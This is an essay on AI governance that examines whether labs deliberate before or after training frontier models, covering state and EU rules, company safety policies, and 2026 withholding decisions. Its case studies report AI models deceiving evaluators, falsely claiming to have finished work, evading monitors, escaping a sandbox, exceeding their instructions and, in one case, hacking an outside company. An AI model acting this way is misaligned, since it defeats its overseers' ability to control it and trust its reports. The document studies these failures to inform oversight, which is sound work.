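California's law covers internal deployment as well as release. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

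A summary that arrives every three months can describe a model that staff have already used for weeks. Anthropic's policy also allows an analysis to come after staff have started using a model. When the company determines that an internal model could pose much greater risks than its earlier models, either by sabotaging the company's work or by automating AI research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, regardless of when staff began using the model. In its next Risk Report, the company must also review its decisions to use such models internally and say whether those decisions still appear reasonable.

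This is deliberation after the fact, but Anthropic does not rely on it alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review that takes place before internal deployment. The company could change this review more easily than a commitment in its policy, because changing such a commitment requires the board's approval.

Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to some large internal deployments in September 2025, and OpenAI's framework covers important agents even if only its staff use them. Under the EU's code of practice, companies promise to continue with "the use of the model" only if they judge the risks acceptable. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is less clear how far European law applies to a model that a company never sells.

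The White House accord does not separate internal use from other use. It asks companies to monitor models during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor must check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board must see that the company fixes any problems. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said in December that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027.

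Such audits could expose a company that ignored its own rules. They will be less useful if the rules are weak, since auditors check whether the controls work as intended. Trump called the accord morally binding but said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

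### What has to happen before and during training

The AI Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company can usually know this before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long.

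Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run will cross the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it will take about three days. California uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which developers its law covers.

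The European notice goes to a body that can ask questions before the model is finished, which is an advantage over a report at release. But the notice is not a request for permission, and the company can start training the same day. The number of operations is a useful sign that a company is building something large, but a poor guide to what the model will be able to do or whether it will be dangerous.

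Companies that sign the code of practice promise to do more. They must assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of computing. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and proceed with developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them, so signing the code is closer to promising to deliberate than to needing a permit.

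Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

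Anthropic's reason resembles the argument that someone else will build it anyway. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force because the total risk depends on what every company does. But it relies on rivals being close behind and less careful, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic has also removed a promise that might have encouraged rivals to make the same one.

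In its present policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two scenarios. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own measures are at least as good.

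A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI research has made AI progress at least twice as fast as before. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If the usual yearly gain is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, the gain would have to reach about 81 times (9 × 9).

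Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where commercial pressure would be greatest. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and it remains free to pause. It did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company may still decide well without a promise, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

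As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter about training. A model reaches "Critical", the higher level, if it could create new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its protections.

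This rule responds to abilities that a model already has, so it cannot prevent the first dangerous one. But companies build models in series, so they can test one model before training the next, and a bad result can lead them to change or cancel the next one. If a company uses its results this way, some deliberation comes before building, which is easy to miss when looking at a single model. The first model to cross a line remains the difficult case, because nobody decided in advance whether to cross it.

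### Why companies test after training

The technical case for waiting is that nobody can fully predict a model's abilities. Developers can predict some things well, including the model's "loss", which measures how wrong it is on average when it predicts the next piece of text during pre-training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. In their experiments, ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, reduced loss by about 11 percent.

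A lower loss does not show which jobs the model can do. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it has an 80 percent chance of success at each step, it completes the job about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90 percent it succeeds 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to do the job. Making a weapon involves many steps, so a company that tested only whether a model could help with all of them might see almost no danger in one model and a great deal in the next.

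The same arithmetic supports the reply, because somebody who measured success at each step would have seen the improvement coming. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and showed that several apparent jumps became gradual when researchers scored the answers differently. Dangerous abilities may still appear without warning, because a tester has to know which steps matter and how to score them well, and some steps may be impossible to test safely.

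OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance, but not all of it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. They wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

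Forecasts can also use results from earlier models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict how well AI agents would do on standard tests. Some methods predicted scores directly from the computing power used or a model's release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. The researchers tested the methods by withholding later results and checking how well they could be predicted from earlier ones.

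Their preferred method predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best published scores were then about 80 percent. The forecast was accurate enough for somebody who wants to know whether agents will soon be useful programmers. It is less helpful to a company that needs to know whether its next model will be just below or just above a dangerous threshold, because a seven-point error could put the prediction on the wrong side. The forecast was also for the best agents in general, and a company needs one for its own model.

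Anthropic tried to build such predictions into its first policy. It would test for dangerous abilities each time the "effective" computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, including in the middle of a training run. This measure also counts better training methods. A model was supposed to pass only if it would need at least six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous, so the next test, at four times, would come first. But this left a margin for error of only a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). A model that needed 3.5 times as much could pass one test by mistake and become dangerous before the next.

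In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later. The next version of the policy dropped the fixed buffer and asked for informal forecasts. The August 2026 Risk Report still lists among the limits of its analysis that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

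A company can also get some warning during training by saving copies of the model and testing them. But these copies have not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, so they may fail tests that the finished model would pass. Briefly training a copy for the test can reduce this problem, but it takes time and computing power, and the result may still underestimate the final model's abilities.

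Companies therefore have good reason to test finished models, because forecasts can miss an important ability. Like Bradbury's argument for building in order to learn, this justifies postponing the decision about use, but not the debate. A company can settle before training which safeguards must be ready and who could stop the run, even if it can't forecast the model's exact abilities.

### Proposals to set limits before training

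In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that at some point it might be important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems", and for leading developers to limit how quickly they increased their computing power. A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute quoted the remark and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The letter asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did so.

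Altman did not say when that point would come, who would conduct the review or whether the reviewer could block training. Even without that power, a review would have required an assessment before training, which is earlier than most of what companies have since promised. No rule in force in December 2026 requires such a review.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI has also supported international approaches to "determining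 when and how development should slow or stop".

The proposal would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go further, which reverses the usual order of building first and debating afterwards. Whether this happens before training depends on how people measure ability. If they can measure it only by testing a finished model, a laboratory will discover that it has passed the limit only after training the model.

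OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

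A limit on perplexity is attractive because perplexity is another way to write the loss, which developers can predict before a large run and monitor during it. They could agree on a limit, estimate whether a planned run would cross it, and stop the run if it came too close. Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon don't give developers that much notice.

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover the regular fall in loss, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

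The last objection is the most damaging. Reinforcement learning after the first training run can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues found that gains now come increasingly from this later training, so a limit on perplexity would control the part of development that matters less. A laboratory could keep its first run small, train the model heavily afterwards and end up with a far more capable system without breaching the limit.

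A laboratory could also game the number. Training a model to hold conversations often makes it worse at predicting text from the web, so a laboratory could look less advanced by measuring the finished assistant instead of the base model. An agreement could specify the text and the version to test, but it would have to cover companies that keep their training data and methods secret.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether AI exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token. Those models were far worse than people at most jobs. Anyone setting a perplexity limit would therefore have to choose how far below the human level a model may go, and nobody has shown how any such number relates to safety.

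Tests of software work, scientific research or hacking measure the abilities that people worry about much more directly than computing power or perplexity do, but their results are much harder to predict before training. Laboratories could use computing power and perplexity to decide when a planned run needs advance review, and tests of particular abilities to decide whether it may continue. It would still be unclear who should review the evidence, since rival laboratories have reasons both to accuse one another and to approve a standard that suits them all.

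In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the general pace of progress. The last two concern development itself and could apply before any release. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

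Anthropic recognized in its October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address how fast research proceeds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on this by mid-January 2027.

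## When AI companies decided how trained models would be used

No rule makes AI companies wait for permission to train a model, so they have mostly chosen for themselves when to deliberate about its use. On three well-known occasions, a company decided to hold back a model it had already trained: OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI again with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. When Anthropic made its decision, its staff had been using the model for six weeks.

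| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Finished by February 2019 | Under way in February 2026, and continued during internal use | Far enough along by September 2026 for an October launch |
| First internal use | Research before the announcement | 24 February, in an early version | Internal tests by September |
| Safety assessment | Before the announcement, then throughout 2019 | 24 hours before wide internal use, then until April | Before the planned launch |
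| Use decision | 14 February 2019: publish only a small version | 7 April: chosen partners only | 28 September: no release |
| What became of the capability | Full model public in November 2019 | Similar models on general release, with safeguards, by November | Base model kept for research; GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) but released only a much smaller version, because the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

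The refusal therefore delayed the release of the full model by almost nine months. OpenAI lost sole control of the capability before then, in August, when two young computer scientists from Brown University published a model of the same size that they had built from OpenAI's description.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the fear of GPT-2 was reasonable at the time, even though the model turned out to be harmless, because OpenAI did not know what it had built or what machine-written text would do to the world.

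### How Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview

Anthropic could tell during training that Mythos Preview was likely to be very capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff could start using versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. This time Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours, because a model working inside the company's systems could damage them.

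During those 24 hours only a small group had access. Specialists in security, alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and interpretability (studying what happens inside them) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior, and in a variant, researchers suppressed the model's internal recognition that it was being tested. In another, researchers replayed a week of real programming requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before letting other staff use the model for programming and similar work.

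The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitoring system detecting it. The model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic made it available to staff on 24 February.

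Anthropic let its own staff use the model six weeks before it announced who outside the company would get access. Mowshowitz calls the decision to allow internal use potentially the most important one, because a more capable model with seriously wrong aims could do fatal damage from inside the company.

### What the 24-hour review missed

Over the following weeks Anthropic saw what it calls "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. One researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help with some code, and the model posted the code on a public web page against the person's wishes.

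In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to break out of a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites. In rarer cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It had seen loosely similar shortcuts during training, but could not tell whether the model would take them in real work. The company later identified several reasons why the review had not settled this. Its automated tester was bad at imitating very long working sessions, where the worst behavior tended to appear. The small group with access tried a narrower range of tasks than the whole staff would, and the one-day limit encouraged everyone to look for the most blatant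 failures.

The behavior was also rare, which makes it hard for any short review to find. If a model does something in one session out of every 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, testers have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen in 1,000 sessions and a 63 percent chance in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Anthropic found that early versions of a model tried to conceal a violation in fewer than one interaction in 100,000, so testers would have needed at least ten times as many sessions to have the same chance of catching that.

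A longer review would have helped, but only up to a point. Keeping most people away from a model limits the damage it can do, but also removes the variety of use that would reveal whether it is dangerous. Bradbury's argument for building in order to learn applies to using a model as well as building it, because some facts about a model come out only when people use it. That is a good reason to start with close supervision and little freedom. Anthropic's staff often gave the model more freedom than earlier models instead, and checked on it less, because it was so reliable.

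Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the incidents. It says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake but has not shown the same severe misbehavior. It plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more realistic tests. The review also took very little time compared with the weeks or months that training takes.

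### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided whether to release Mythos Preview based on its skill at hacking. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although in a test without some of the browser's usual defenses. In a simulation run by outside testers, it completed an attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in another simulation, of an industrial control system.

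The same skill helps people who repair software, so Anthropic gave a number of organizations that maintain important software access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity only. It urged these partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. Anthropic had already shared earlier versions with some outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents of this kind.

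In a footnote, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, it had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The policy mainly addressed such weapons, sabotage by the model and the automation of research, not the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

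Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy failed to identify this danger, especially since Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the new version in February. He takes some comfort in the company's decision to hold the model back anyway. In his view, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to act sensibly, because the company doesn't need the policy if it will, and the policy won't protect anyone if it won't.

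Written rules matter because an employee who wants to stop a launch can point to them, and an outsider can check whether the company obeyed them. If Anthropic's leaders had wanted to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April, critics would have found little in the policy to quote against them. Their decision not to release it to everyone is still good evidence that a company can deliberate seriously after training and refuse a use that its own rules allow.

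Anthropic did not intend the restriction to be permanent. It wrote in April that it was working on the next generation of models for general use and on the safeguards they would need. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

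### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the launch had been cancelled, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

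Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

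Both failings matter more the longer a model works alone, and people wanted this model for long stretches of unsupervised work. A model that works overnight without asking before each step can exceed its instructions for hours, and its owner depends on its report in the morning.

Refusing was also easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only an improvement. Mythos Preview was harder to give up, since it was much more capable than anything Anthropic was selling at the time.

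Outside researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University praises the company for stopping but says such choices should not depend only on its voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to set enforceable limits and thinks talk of slowing down has produced little change. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it odd that anyone debates the matter, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He would slow deployment while continuing research.

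The comparison with cars is fair for the sale itself. But unlike a car with bad brakes, an AI model may do harm before it leaves the company, because staff test and use it there. OpenAI seems to accept this. Jain said the company wants development to be safe internally as well as after release. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) had announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra models would have to pass alignment tests before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" suggests that some staff use a model before it passes.

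OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but said it would use the same base model for further research, investigate the failures and strengthen its monitoring, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the Journal's report. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

### Harm from models that nobody has released

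In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that testing a model just before release is too late for several dangers. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse a model that has no safeguards yet, and the model itself may do harm while the company uses it internally. METR wanted companies to test earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and tell outsiders more about unreleased models.

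Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made a broader argument that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It was most concerned about companies that use their best models to do AI research. Each model could help build a better one, and progress could outpace anyone's ability to control it before outsiders noticed. A company could also gain great economic or political power this way without the public knowing. Apollo pointed out that other industries have to follow safety rules, such as those for handling dangerous germs, well before a product reaches a customer.

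Internal use carries a risk that release does not, because employees often give a model access that no customer would have, to the company's code, computers and passwords. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review for this reason. One could still argue that internal use is much safer than release, because employees are few compared with the public, the company knows who they are, and it can watch what the model does and turn it off. The experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this argument, since monitoring caught the incidents and Anthropic judged the risk manageable.

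In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The events unfolded in this order:

- **July.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included an unreleased one, according to eWeek. During the test, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Sam Altman called it a significant security incident "during evaluation of our models", as quoted by Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.
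- **Late July.** Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added seven short points of its own and promised a fuller account after an internal review.
- **August.** METR published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.
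- **18 August.** OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.
- **16 November.** California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A review before release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. A review before internal deployment might not have either, because the harm came from a test, and a company needs tests to decide whether its staff may use a model. Measuring a dangerous ability means letting the model exercise it, so testing is itself a kind of use, and the company must decide separately where and how to do it.

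By November OpenAI was treating the stages separately. The headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk* cover containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal deployment, and protecting against misuse once outsiders have access.

METR's argument looks stronger after 2026 than when it was published, since an unreleased model has now harmed an outside company. Apollo's larger fears, of runaway progress and hidden power, remain predictions, though there is some evidence about the advantage a company can gain in private. Mowshowitz quotes a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought this was far from enough to double the overall speed of progress. Such estimates are also often too high, because people are bad at judging how long a task would have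 taken them without AI.

### Did refusing end the capability?

None of the three decisions to withhold a model eliminated its capabilities. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and then published it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, kept using it, and later sold similar models to the public with safeguards. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra as a product but kept the base model and released a successor within two months.

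This is partly because companies have little reason to destroy something so expensive. Deleting the weights would also accomplish little, because the staff would still know how to make the model again, just as researchers would still have known how to make the altered H5N1 viruses if those had been destroyed. To end a capability, a company would also have to decide not to train another model with it, and hope that no rival trained one.

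A delay can still be valuable. Anthropic's partners could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, and OpenAI had time to work on the deception it had found. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it and how soon others catch up. Outsiders caught up with GPT-2 in about six months, and little harm followed. If they caught up that quickly with a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the harm could be far more serious.

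Changing who has a capability raises the separate problem of who gets to choose. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws it found to attack others, and he credits the company for refusing that power. He adds that "we" will have to decide when to widen access, but that it is unclear who "we" are. In April 2026 the decision rested largely with a private company. Its choice gave an early advantage to large organizations that maintain important software, and businesses outside the program had to rely on those organizations to share the benefits.

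Anthropic's decision has a reasonable defense. Someone had to decide quickly, Anthropic knew the model best, and giving access to defenders first is less drastic than giving it to everyone or no one. But these arguments support a temporary decision, and they don't give Anthropic a public mandate to keep deciding alone.

In both 2026 cases, the company could refuse and still keep the benefits of having built the model. It could study the model, use what it had learned for the next one and, in Anthropic's case, have its staff work with the model every day. A company therefore gives up much less by refusing to release a model than by refusing to train it, so these decisions are weaker evidence that a company would also give up a project before building it.

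### OpenAI's case for learning through gradual release

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each one to make the next safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Altman defended this in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he also foresaw independent review before training. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it, which they would not have if a single powerful system arrived suddenly.

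The approach also rests on the claim that nobody can foresee how people will use a general tool. OpenAI's *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) gives some evidence for this. Before releasing GPT-3, the company worried a great deal about political disinformation. It then found people misusing the model in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as writing spam for dubious medical products. Even long debate before release seems unlikely to have made medical spam a leading concern.

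A later example supports both building first and deliberating first. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Release revealed the problem, and OpenAI could reverse the update because the model ran on its own computers. But some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and the company could have learned part of what release revealed by listening to them instead of launching anyway.

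Critics also object that the people who bear the risks of a release have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Defenders of gradual release can answer that makers learn something from every new product, and that a company can start with a small group. Doctors likewise keep learning about a drug after it goes on sale, but only after it has been tested on volunteers who know they are in a trial. Early access for informed partners resembles such a trial much more than a launch to hundreds of millions of people does.

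Gradual release works only if the steps are small and there is time to learn between them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how little daily life changed once computers could converse like people, a milestone that had seemed impossibly distant. This is encouraging about past steps but is weaker evidence about future ones. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases and concluded that the public should not have it yet.

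The time between releases has also become short. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6 Astra, two more GPT-6 models called Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months, but it did not keep to that plan. Two months is long enough to notice flattery or spam, but not slower effects on society, and barely long enough to change how the company trains its next model.

OpenAI could reply that withholding models makes the steps larger. A company keeps training while it withholds a model, so the public faces several steps at once when the company next releases one. This argument has considerable merit, and Apollo's worry about secret progress supports it, because people cannot prepare for abilities they have never seen. But the size of a step also depends on how fast a company trains. The case for gradual release therefore gives no reason to prefer releasing sooner over training more slowly, since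 either can keep the steps small.

In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that dangerous AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. He said the release was an early example of iterative deployment rather than a departure from it, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait.

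Brundage seems to be right about the history. In 2019 OpenAI published a small model and studied what people did with it before publishing a larger one. It was open to withholding a model because of what it had learned from the previous release. This is different from releasing every model on schedule and fixing the problems afterwards, even if a company uses the same name for both.

A company can also learn some of what a release would teach it without releasing anything. Anthropic replayed its staff's real requests to Mythos Preview before giving them access, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among its methods, alongside monitoring during training and internal use. These methods are best at finding bad behavior by the model. They are much less likely to reveal the uses that millions of people will think of, and the case for learning from release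 is strongest for those uses.

Gradual release of a single model follows the build-first norm, because the company trains the model and then learns from the public what it is for. A company that gradually releases a series of models can depart from the norm if it has time to learn from each model before training the next and is willing to change its plans based on what it learns.

### Projects that companies dropped before training

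The best public example of such a change of plan is OpenAI's pause in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. The pause affected the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, so OpenAI held back before it had the capability, though it was only postponing the work. It released Astra, which was already far enough along to test, to the public a few weeks later.

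Outsiders know about this pause because OpenAI chose to announce it, a month after a public scandal. They know about GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a name and a launch date, and because a newspaper found out. A training run that somebody turned down at a planning meeting has no name or launch date, and is as hard to count as the experiments that biologists quietly drop. A company also has a reason to keep it private, since rivals would learn what the company had considered and why it stopped.

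The three decisions to withhold a model are therefore a biased sample, because refusals are easiest to see after training. They are little evidence of how often, if ever, companies turned down dangerous projects before training. Even a complete list of canceled runs would be hard to interpret, because companies also cancel runs when chips are scarce or a method looks unpromising, and they may later say they made a commercial decision out of caution.

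On the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as something to work toward. If companies wrote such documents, including for runs they decided against, and let an outside body read them, that body could count those decisions, which now go unseen.
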